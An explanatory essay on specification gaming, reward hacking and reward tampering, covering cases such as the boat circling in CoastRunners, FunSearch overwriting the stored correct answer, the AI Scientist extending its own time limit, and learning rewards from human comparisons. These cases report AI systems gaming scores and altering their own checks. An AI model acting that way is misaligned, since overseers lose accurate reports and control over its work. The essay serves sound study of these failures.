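# Human feedback and joint evaluation as checks on AI systems that pursue goals too literally

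## What it means for an AI system to take a goal too literally

An AI system takes a goal too literally when it satisfies the goal's wording, or earns the score attached to it, without doing what the people who set the goal wanted. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard example. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another, but at one stage of their work the arm learned to flip the brick over instead.

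The researchers trained the arm by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that is supposed to track how well it is doing. The rule by which the program chooses its actions is its policy. Here the policy was a neural network that took in the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the two bricks, and put out a speed for each of nine joints. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to raise the quantity

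J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]

which is the expected sum of the rewards r over time. At step t, xₜ is the state of the arm and bricks and uₜ is the action; γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The researchers' wishes enter this expression only through r. If r gives points for something other than stacking, training makes the arm better at that other thing.

An obvious choice for r is one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. Popov and colleagues tried it, and the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So they used graded rewards: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in one version they measured the height at the wrong point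 on the brick. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is also raised when the brick lies upside down. The arm could therefore earn the reward by flipping the brick, which is much easier than lifting and placing it. Popov and colleagues mention the fault in half a sentence, among several surprises they met while designing the reward. It did not last, and their finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

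The height of the bottom face was a proxy reward, the measurable score that training optimises. The true reward is how good the outcome is by the standard people care about, which in this case was a red block sitting on a blue one. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at a reward or score, especially during reinforcement learning, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. People can do both as well. A student who copies a classmate's homework for the mark is gaming a specification.

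Misspecification is a fault in the reward, and gaming occurs when a system exploits that fault. A faulty reward can go unnoticed for years if no system is capable enough to exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, so getting the reward right matters more as algorithms improve. By 2020 they had collected around 60 cases of gaming, including a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing. They do not treat this behaviour as a defect of the algorithm. The same search for unexpected solutions produced move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, against Lee Sedol, which startled human experts and helped win the game. Whether a surprising solution counts as brilliance or gaming depends on how well the stated goal matched what its designers wanted, and Krakovna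 and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to draw the line.

### From King Midas to perverse instantiation

The worry that a goal will be taken too literally is much older than AI. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and drink turned to gold too.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied stories about wishes granted too literally to real machines. He drew on the checkers programs of his day, which adjusted their play using records of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had programmed them. He imagined a similar machine controlling the weapons in a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted,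 the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything else, even national survival. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he cannot sell all the bottles it makes. He retold "The Monkey's Paw" as well, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

Wiener worried about late correction as much as wrong goals. People can always criticise a machine in principle, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". The owner of the bottle factory, for example, learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A switch doesn't help someone who lacks the information to know when to use it, and a machine that works faster than people can follow will tend to leave them without that information. Any proposal to use human judgement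 as a safeguard has to address this problem.

The best-known modern name for this worry is "perverse instantiation", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as an AI doing what someone asked in an unforeseen and destructive way because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making people smile. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile is quicker and easier than telling jokes. Bostrom argues that adding a rule against direct interference with facial muscles would not solve the problem, and the reading group's summary mentions neurochemicals as another way to make people smile. Unlike Wiener, Bostrom assumes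 a system so capable that nobody would get a second try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had explored the same trouble with patches in a thought experiment, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his mother inside. He owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever outcome he specifies more probable, and he wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", since people can't tell in advance which of their values a plan will violate.

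### Whether a capable system would know better

An AI system can take a goal too literally because it misunderstands what people meant, or because training shaped it to work for the score even when it understands them perfectly well. The 2017 robot arm does not illustrate this difference well, since its inputs were joint angles and brick positions and its designers could convey their intentions only through reward. The difference matters a great deal for systems that read and write, because better comprehension corrects misunderstanding but does not necessarily change what a system works towards.

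Some critics argue that a really intelligent machine could not pursue the literal wording of a goal at the expense of its intended meaning. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticised the scenario in which a superintelligent computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, puts everyone on an intravenous drip. He wrote that we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this as the way to universal happiness, so it is odd to attribute the plan to a mind clever enough to overpower humanity. Bill Hibbard made the same objection in 2006 to aYpothetical AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, because it would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

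Loosemore's fuller argument is that any capable system would know it can be wrong, because its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its reasoning short for lack of time. If its programmers told it that the drip plan was itself evidence of a design error, it would go ahead only if it did not care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind that indifference the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he thinks no coherent mind could hold it while knowing its own limits. In his view, a machine that knew its limits would sooner redesign itself to weigh many loose constraints at once, as he believes human brains do.

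This is a good argument against a machine that refuses to revise its beliefs. It is weaker against a machine with the wrong goal, because evidence cannot overturn a goal. The system can learn quite reliably from the programmers' protest what they meant, but that information changes its plans only if it is already aiming at what they meant. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, illustrates this with people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. They do not come to abhor contraceptives, because they feel no duty to serve the purpose of the process that made them.

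Yudkowsky made this reply in a passage that Loosemore reproduces. He says that people imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent who reviews the code and fixes the programmer's mistakes, when in fact the code is all there is. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, in an essay that Barnett quotes, adds that programmers set the goal while their own understanding of human values is imperfect, and that the resulting imperfect goal keeps directing the system long after it has become clever enough to see the flaw. Telling the system to replace its goal with the right one later does not help, because somebody would have to code "the right one" too.

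Loosemore suggested building in a check that compares the system's motives with what the programmers say they intended. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had proposed such a check in 2011 and thought it a very good idea. In the same place, Yudkowsky had warned that a system aiming to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the system would rewire the programmers before asking them, if it has to ask first. I think Loosemore was picturing a check that the system must pass before acting, while Yudkowsky was picturing one that contributes to the system's score and so gives it one more quantity to increase.

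Language models have since provided evidence on part of the dispute. Barnett observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and gave sensible answers when he asked which outcomes were good or bad. MIRI's Nate Soares had told an audience in 2017 that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, was a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail so dramatically at such a task. He claimed that people could now ask a machine how good an outcome was and get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give, and that MIRI had expected this to be harder than it turned out to be. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

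Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of; the difficulty was making it prefer the same things. In a May 2024 note, he said that his burning building example was likewise about what an AI must value, not what it can understand. Another participant compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers, which is easy but does not help make a powerful system act on the answer. Others asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two camps. He suggested that present models do care about our preferences, but that it is unclear whether they will still do so under much stronger optimisation or will start maximising people's approval instead.

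Barnett has the stronger argument about everyday requests. A model that can read an instruction in context seldom needs to be told not to cause an explosion, and evaluators can use its grasp of what people want. Loosemore is partly right too, since language models are neural networks and resemble his web of loose constraints more than the rigid logic engine he attacked. But Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that a model can understand what people want without being trained to do it. Reinforcement learning changes a language model according to how its outputs are scored, much as it changed the arm. If a faulty test gives full marks to a program that does not work, training favours that program whether or not the model could have explained the fault. Newer models have gamed tests even though they could recognise, when asked, that nobody wanted them to.

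### Why human judgement looks like a remedy

Krakovna and colleagues observe that people can often judge a result more easily than they can define success in advance. A fuller description of a stacked block would have to say that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the top face of the blue block. If one condition is left out, the arm may meet the description without stacking the block properly. Someone watching the arm on video can see that the block is upside down without such a list.

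Yudkowsky's example of the burning building suggests why. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they picture the result and see that she would be dead, not because they have memorised a rule against it. A written goal has to include such judgements in advance, for every path a machine might take. An evaluator, meaning a person whose judgement of a system's behaviour is used to train, correct or approve the system, can make them one at a time, about things the system has done or proposed.

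The advantage often holds, but not always. A misplaced block is easier to spot than a mistake deep in a long program. Timing also matters. People can watch a simulated arm fumble its bricks thousands of times, but the man in the wheelchair learns what was wrong with his wish only when the gas main explodes. His Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but the device steers away from any future in which he presses it, so the absence of a complaint becomes part of its goal. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

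People can apply their judgement at different stages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare or rate a system's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is then trained to score well on those predictions instead of on a hand-written formula. In joint evaluation, which many papers call scalable or amplified oversight, people judge outputs that are too long or too technical for one person alone, with help from AI assistants that look for errors or argue about the output's merits. People can also settle what they mean with the system before it acts, through questions, stated assumptions or a plan that they approve, so that a misreading can be found while it is still easy to correct.

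## How a written reward comes apart from what was wanted

A hand-written reward can go wrong in several ways. It may give credit for steps towards the goal, so that the system scores higher by doing something else than by reaching the goal. It may describe the goal incompletely or rest on a false assumption about the environment. Sometimes the system can alter the reward itself during training. Krakovna and colleagues divide the causes roughly this way, and also include faults in rewards learned from people. Someone watching the system would notice some of these faults at once but would see no sign of others.

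### Points for progress

The graded rewards that helped the robot arm learn to stack its bricks are an example of reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards on the way to a goal. The boat-racing game CoastRunners has such rewards built in, because players score points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on that score in 2016, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes the researchers' account. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

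An example with invented numbers shows why training settles on circling. Suppose finishing the race earns 100 points in total and takes 60 seconds, while circling earns 30 points every 10 seconds. In those 60 seconds, the circling boat earns 6 × 30 = 180 points. A designer might raise the reward for finishing to 200, but a boat that never finishes can keep circling for as long as the game runs, and it reaches 210 points on its seventh circle. Discounting later rewards favors circling even more, because the reward for finishing comes at the end, while circling earns points from the start. With a discount of 1% per second, the 200 points for finishing are worth about 109 at the start of the race, and the first six circles are worth about 128.

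This fault depended on the scoring rules, on targets that reappear, and on a lagoon where three of them sit close together, so nobody could have found it by reading the rules alone. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been slightly different.

There is a way to pay for progress that cannot create such a circle. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked it out in 1999, and Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives the formula. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to the goal. For each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives an extra reward

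F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. If γ = 1, the agent gains exactly as much as the potential rises, and loses as much as it falls. Suppose the boat passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and comes back to s₀. Its extra reward for the whole loop is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

since every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential measures distance along the course, a circle in the lagoon might take the boat from 40 to 45 to 50 and back to 40, for rewards of 5, 5 and −10. The points in CoastRunners had no such negative part. The boat collected them on the way round and gave nothing back when it returned to where it had been.

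When γ is less than 1, a single loop no longer sums to exactly zero, but the intermediate terms still cancel over a whole run. After n steps the discounted total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a long run the first part shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Adding the same amount to every policy's score cannot change which policy scores best. Ng and colleagues proved that this holds for any choice of Φ, though a poor choice will not speed up learning.

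Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy under the designer's original reward. If that reward was already wrong, shaping helps the agent find the wrong behaviour sooner.

### An outcome described incompletely

Osei demonstrated this in a simulated room of 25 squares, with four dirty squares and one bin. Her agent could move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or put a rug over a dirty square. The proxy reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. The true reward counted units of dirt delivered to the bin. Osei helped the agent navigate with potential-based shaping, which could not have caused the failure that followed. After 500 practice runs, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had delivered no dirt to the bin. It had covered two of the dirty squares with rugs.

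The written reward checked that no square looked dirty, which is only part of what people mean by a clean room, and left out where the dirt went. The robot arm that flipped its brick exploited a similar omission. Osei also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hid dirt and one that always took it to the bin, and ran them in 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor's score and got 0 on the true reward, while the one that used the bin averaged 23.9 and got 3.6. A designer who saw only the sensor readings could not have told the two apart.

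Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt and for ending a run with undelivered dirt in its vacuum. She proved that in this small world the proxy score always equals the true score plus the number of these violations, because every unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends up covered, delivered or still in the vacuum. With the penalty and some demonstrations of proper cleaning, the agent stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four units, though by her own count it finished the run carrying a third unit. The experiment used one fixed layout, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work elsewhere. The method also depended on Osei knowing both tricks in advance, and a designer who could list every way of cheating could easily have written a better reward in the first place.

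### False assumptions about the environment

A reward can describe the right outcome and still fail because the designer was wrong about how an agent could achieve it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The task relied on mistaken assumptions about the simulator's physics, which allowed movement the designer had not thought to forbid.

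Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a gap between the designer's simplified picture of the world and the world the agent acts in. They argue that such gaps also exist outside simulators, so the problem is not limited to simulator bugs. For instance, a system managing real traffic might find a software flaw in the routing network that its designers never considered.

A 2002 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, supports them. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies a design and keeps the versions that score best, to look for an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set a circuit's rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but its output jumped about on an oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell worked out that the circuit had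 evolved into a radio receiver. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, picking up signals from nearby computers that stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that the test measured. The researchers had assumed that any signal coming out of the circuit would have started there, and a simulator bug could not have been to blame because the experiment didn't use a simulator.

Correcting one false assumption often exposes another. OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable walls, boxes and ramps. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing wall by striking a corner at the right angle. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which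 worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't on the ground.

### A system that can change its own reward

Designers also tend to assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the reward itself. But every reward is stored somewhere, in a computer's memory or in a person's head, and the agent may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. Their examples in 2020 were hypothetical. A navigation system might nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, or a very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its reward to a high value.

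Dharna and colleagues have since recorded a real, much smaller case. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that try to solve mathematical problems, and keeps the programs that score best. The researchers' code checked each answer by comparing it with a correct one held in memory. FunSearch found the memory address of the correct answer and changed what was stored there, which made the comparison easier to pass and raised the score without improving the mathematics.

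The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI and two universities, writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. Its developers had given each experiment a two-hour limit. When one ran out of time, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The developers found such edits easy to spot because they could read the altered line, but a person looking only at the finished experiment would have seen nothing wrong with it.

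Some researchers treat tampering as a separate problem from gaming a badly written reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, think the boundary is imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering too, provided that the effects of tampering appear in the state the reward depends on. On that view, the FunSearch researchers' reward had an omission, much like Osei's sensor. The practical difference is that the FunSearch omission was in the checking code, where a designer working on the mathematical problem would be less likely to look.

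### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know whether careful design could rule out all such failures. They compare policies by their value J, the expected total reward. Two rewards, a proxy and a true one, form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

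They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

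Ignoring the differences in value between rooms can also be harmless, up to a point. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe, because it rates the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen and the owner would get 2.5 instead of 3. The two cases differ only in the kitchen's value, so the designer would have to know the true values quite accurately to tell which one applied.

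The main theorem concerns what happens when policies may also involve chance. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if both put all policies in exactly the same order. A useful proxy would therefore have to agree with the true reward about every comparison. (The abstract of the paper mentions only the trivial case, which makes the result sound even bleaker than it is.)

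In the cleaning robot example, random choice makes the seemingly safe proxy that counts the attic and bedroom fail. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the coin-tossing robot higher, although it is worth less to the owner. This happens because the coin toss creates a policy worth less than one clean room, which the proxy still scores above zero.

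A similar argument works in general. Suppose two rewards agree about the best and the worst policy, but some third policy lies 70% of the way from worst to best on the true reward and only 40% of the way on the proxy. A policy that follows the best one with probability 55% and the worst one otherwise lies 55% of the way on both scales, so it beats the third policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. The rewards can avoid such disagreements only if every policy lies at the same point on both scales, in which case they rank all policies identically. This argument assumes that a policy can choose once at the start and stick to the choice, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that decide afresh in each state. Considering only policies that already do nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not rule out these disagreements either.

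Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies does help. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. That is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy worked before the coin was added. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but not that a designer will find it.

The definition counts a pair as hackable if even one bad comparison exists, however unlikely training is to encounter it. It is also symmetrical, so it includes behaviour with a low proxy score and a very good true outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it doesn't matter if its reward fails to credit it for doing so. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Still, the theorem means that we can't expect a simple reward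 for a narrow task to be safe by construction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and then check the policy itself before using it.

### More capable agents and the same faulty reward

Experiments are needed to find out how often training reaches the bad comparisons. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept by the wrong quantity, and one measured only part of the road network. They then trained agents of different ability on each proxy and scored them on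 both the proxy and the true reward. They varied ability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As further checks, they varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information.

In one traffic task, cars on a slip road had to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward was based on short journey times, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled with only a slight disturbance to the others. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road and never let them join. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average journey became much longer because the cars on the slip road stayed there.

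Larger networks did worse on the true reward for five of the nine proxies: three of the four in traffic, one of the two for COVID, and the one for insulin. In four of the five, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions. They make it hard to predict how a large system will behave by testing a small one. On the slip road, nothing in the small networks' behaviour indicated what the larger ones would do.

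The insulin case deserves some scepticism. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk and raised the cost. Pan and colleagues have in mind a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, and the proxy is wrong for that patient, but many others would call the same policy an improvement. Whether the larger networks did worse therefore depends on whose standard counts as the true reward, which the experimenters chose.

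Greater ability did not always do harm. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the ordinary game score. With the other Riverraid proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually did.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together in most of the cases they examined, even for agents that were hacking the proxy. The slip road was the exception. A correlation describes only the behaviour an agent showed when it was measured, and training moves the agent towards behaviour that was rare or absent then. In their results, the correlation was weaker after training than near the start.

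They also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, by comparing each one with a smaller policy that people had already approved. None of their detectors was reliable. Each scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

These networks were small by today's standards and were trained from scratch on deliberately faulty rewards, so "five out of nine" does not estimate how often an ordinary reward goes wrong. The experiments do show that a proxy can pass its tests with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one, and some later cases support this.

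### What collections of cases can show

Most of what people know about specification gaming comes from lists of examples. Krakovna announced the best-known list in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several older lists and invited readers to submit more examples, asking for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. *AI Finds A Way*, which she co-wrote and which appeared in August 2026, contains 26 longer accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, though a few of those add details to experiments that were already public. The abstract's example of algorithms bypassing human oversight in a manipulation task is the already well-known grasping robot of 2017, which only appeared to be holding an object.

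In one of the new accounts, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, an old computer game set in a dungeon, and reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. They told Dharna and colleagues that it succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than any earlier method. When they looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it stayed on the first level, hunted for a creature called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster beside the agent would look like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted it as the Oracle. Earlier agents had played in the same environment without finding the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs found it because it explored better, helped by a reward based on a language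 model's judgement of what progress in the game looks like.

Researchers training teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II rewarded them for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that grow back, and the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The agent that went in circles in CoastRunners exploited its reward in the same way. In later experiments without the damage reward, scores rose and the researchers thought that training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took control of the units, and it was quite good at winning.

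Skill at the intended task can also protect against gaming, as a case from Minecraft suggests. OpenAI trained an agent that had first learned to imitate human players from videos, and rewarded it for obtaining items such as a crafting table. A glitch in the game made an unusable item appear in the player's inventory without the player having made it. The agent learned to collect rewards through the glitch and never got as far as making a wooden pickaxe. An agent that had started from videos of only the first few minutes of play did not get stuck this way. The researchers think it was better at the basic steps, and so got far enough to earn the larger rewards that need real tools. Skill protects in this way only when playing as intended earns more reward in the end. It would not have helped in CoastRunners, where playing as intended earned less however well the boat was steered.

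Cases like these are good evidence of what can happen. A single one refutes the claim that a particular check can't be fooled, and a designer can go through the list looking for similar weaknesses in a new reward. When similar failures appear under different training methods, they are also hard to blame on a quirk of one algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm once produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and Dharna and colleagues report a simulated humanoid, trained by a different method, that glided on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground.

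The collections don't show how common gaming is, because people don't submit the training runs in which it could have occurred but nothing odd happened. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that could be seen as unsafe, and they approached some researchers directly because they expected them to have one. At least one of the stories they chose, AlphaGo's move 37, isn't a failure. This selection makes gaming look more common than it is, while the absence of cases nobody noticed makes it look rarer. The growth of the lists doesn't show that gaming has become more frequent either, because more people now train AI systems and more of them know where to submit examples. Estimating a rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of every attempt, an approach researchers have since used for language models on coding tests.

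## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Osei, Pan and the CoastRunners researchers all trained their agents on rewards fixed in advance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead tried learning the reward from people's choices while the agent was training. They had in mind tasks like scrambling an egg, which are easier to judge than to define. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score every action would take far too much time. In their method, people judge only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model trained on those judgements scores the rest.

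### One round of the method

At first the agent acts more or less at random. The software cuts one- to two-second clips from recordings of the agent's behaviour and shows an evaluator two of them side by side. The evaluator picks the clip in which better things happen, calls the pair a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the software discards them.

The reward model is a neural network that predicts a numerical reward for each moment from what the agent observed and did. Training adjusts it so that the clips people chose get higher total rewards than the clips they rejected. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. As the policy changes, the agent's new behavior supplies new clips to compare. These processes all run at the same time, so the evaluator's latest choices keep updating the reward while the agent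 trains on it.

The software also has to choose which clips to show people. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Evaluators answered the most questions early on and fewer later. They kept answering questions because a policy trained for long against a fixed reward model can increase its predicted reward while its behaviour gets worse (overoptimisation).

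### From choices to a number

A choice between two clips is not a reward, so the method needs a rule that connects them. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that an evaluator will choose A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

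If the rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons therefore can't establish whether both clips are good or both are terrible.

To fit the reward model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

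loss = −Σ [ μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A) ]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons so far. If the evaluator chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; for a tie, both are ½. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the evaluator chose A. If the evaluator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The push on the difference R_A − R_B is also larger after a surprise: 0.73 in B's favour, compared with 0.27 in A's favour when the prediction was right.

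A series of simple choices can produce a graded reward. If evaluators choose clips like A over clips like B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's total reward is 1 higher than B's. If they choose A 95% of the time, the best difference is about 2.9.

One mistake by an evaluator could do a lot of damage. When two clips' totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005 of being chosen, so an evaluator who presses the wrong key produces a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Half of those random answers favour the worse clip, so its probability never drops below 5% and the loss from one mistake never exceeds about 3.

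### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks that already had a built-in reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. They also removed the signal that an attempt had ended, since a robot whose attempts end when it falls over can learn from that alone that falling is bad. Most of the evaluators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. For comparison, the researchers ran a simulated evaluator that always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward.

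On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the built-in reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. On a task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons also worked better than simulated ones. The researchers had told the human evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this proved more useful than the built-in reward's bonus for staying upright.

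The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any points to learn from. Evaluators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but never played as well as those trained on the score, even when a simulated evaluator made the comparisons. In Qbert, the agent trained by people did not get past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds from that game are hard to understand. Each result with human evaluators comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

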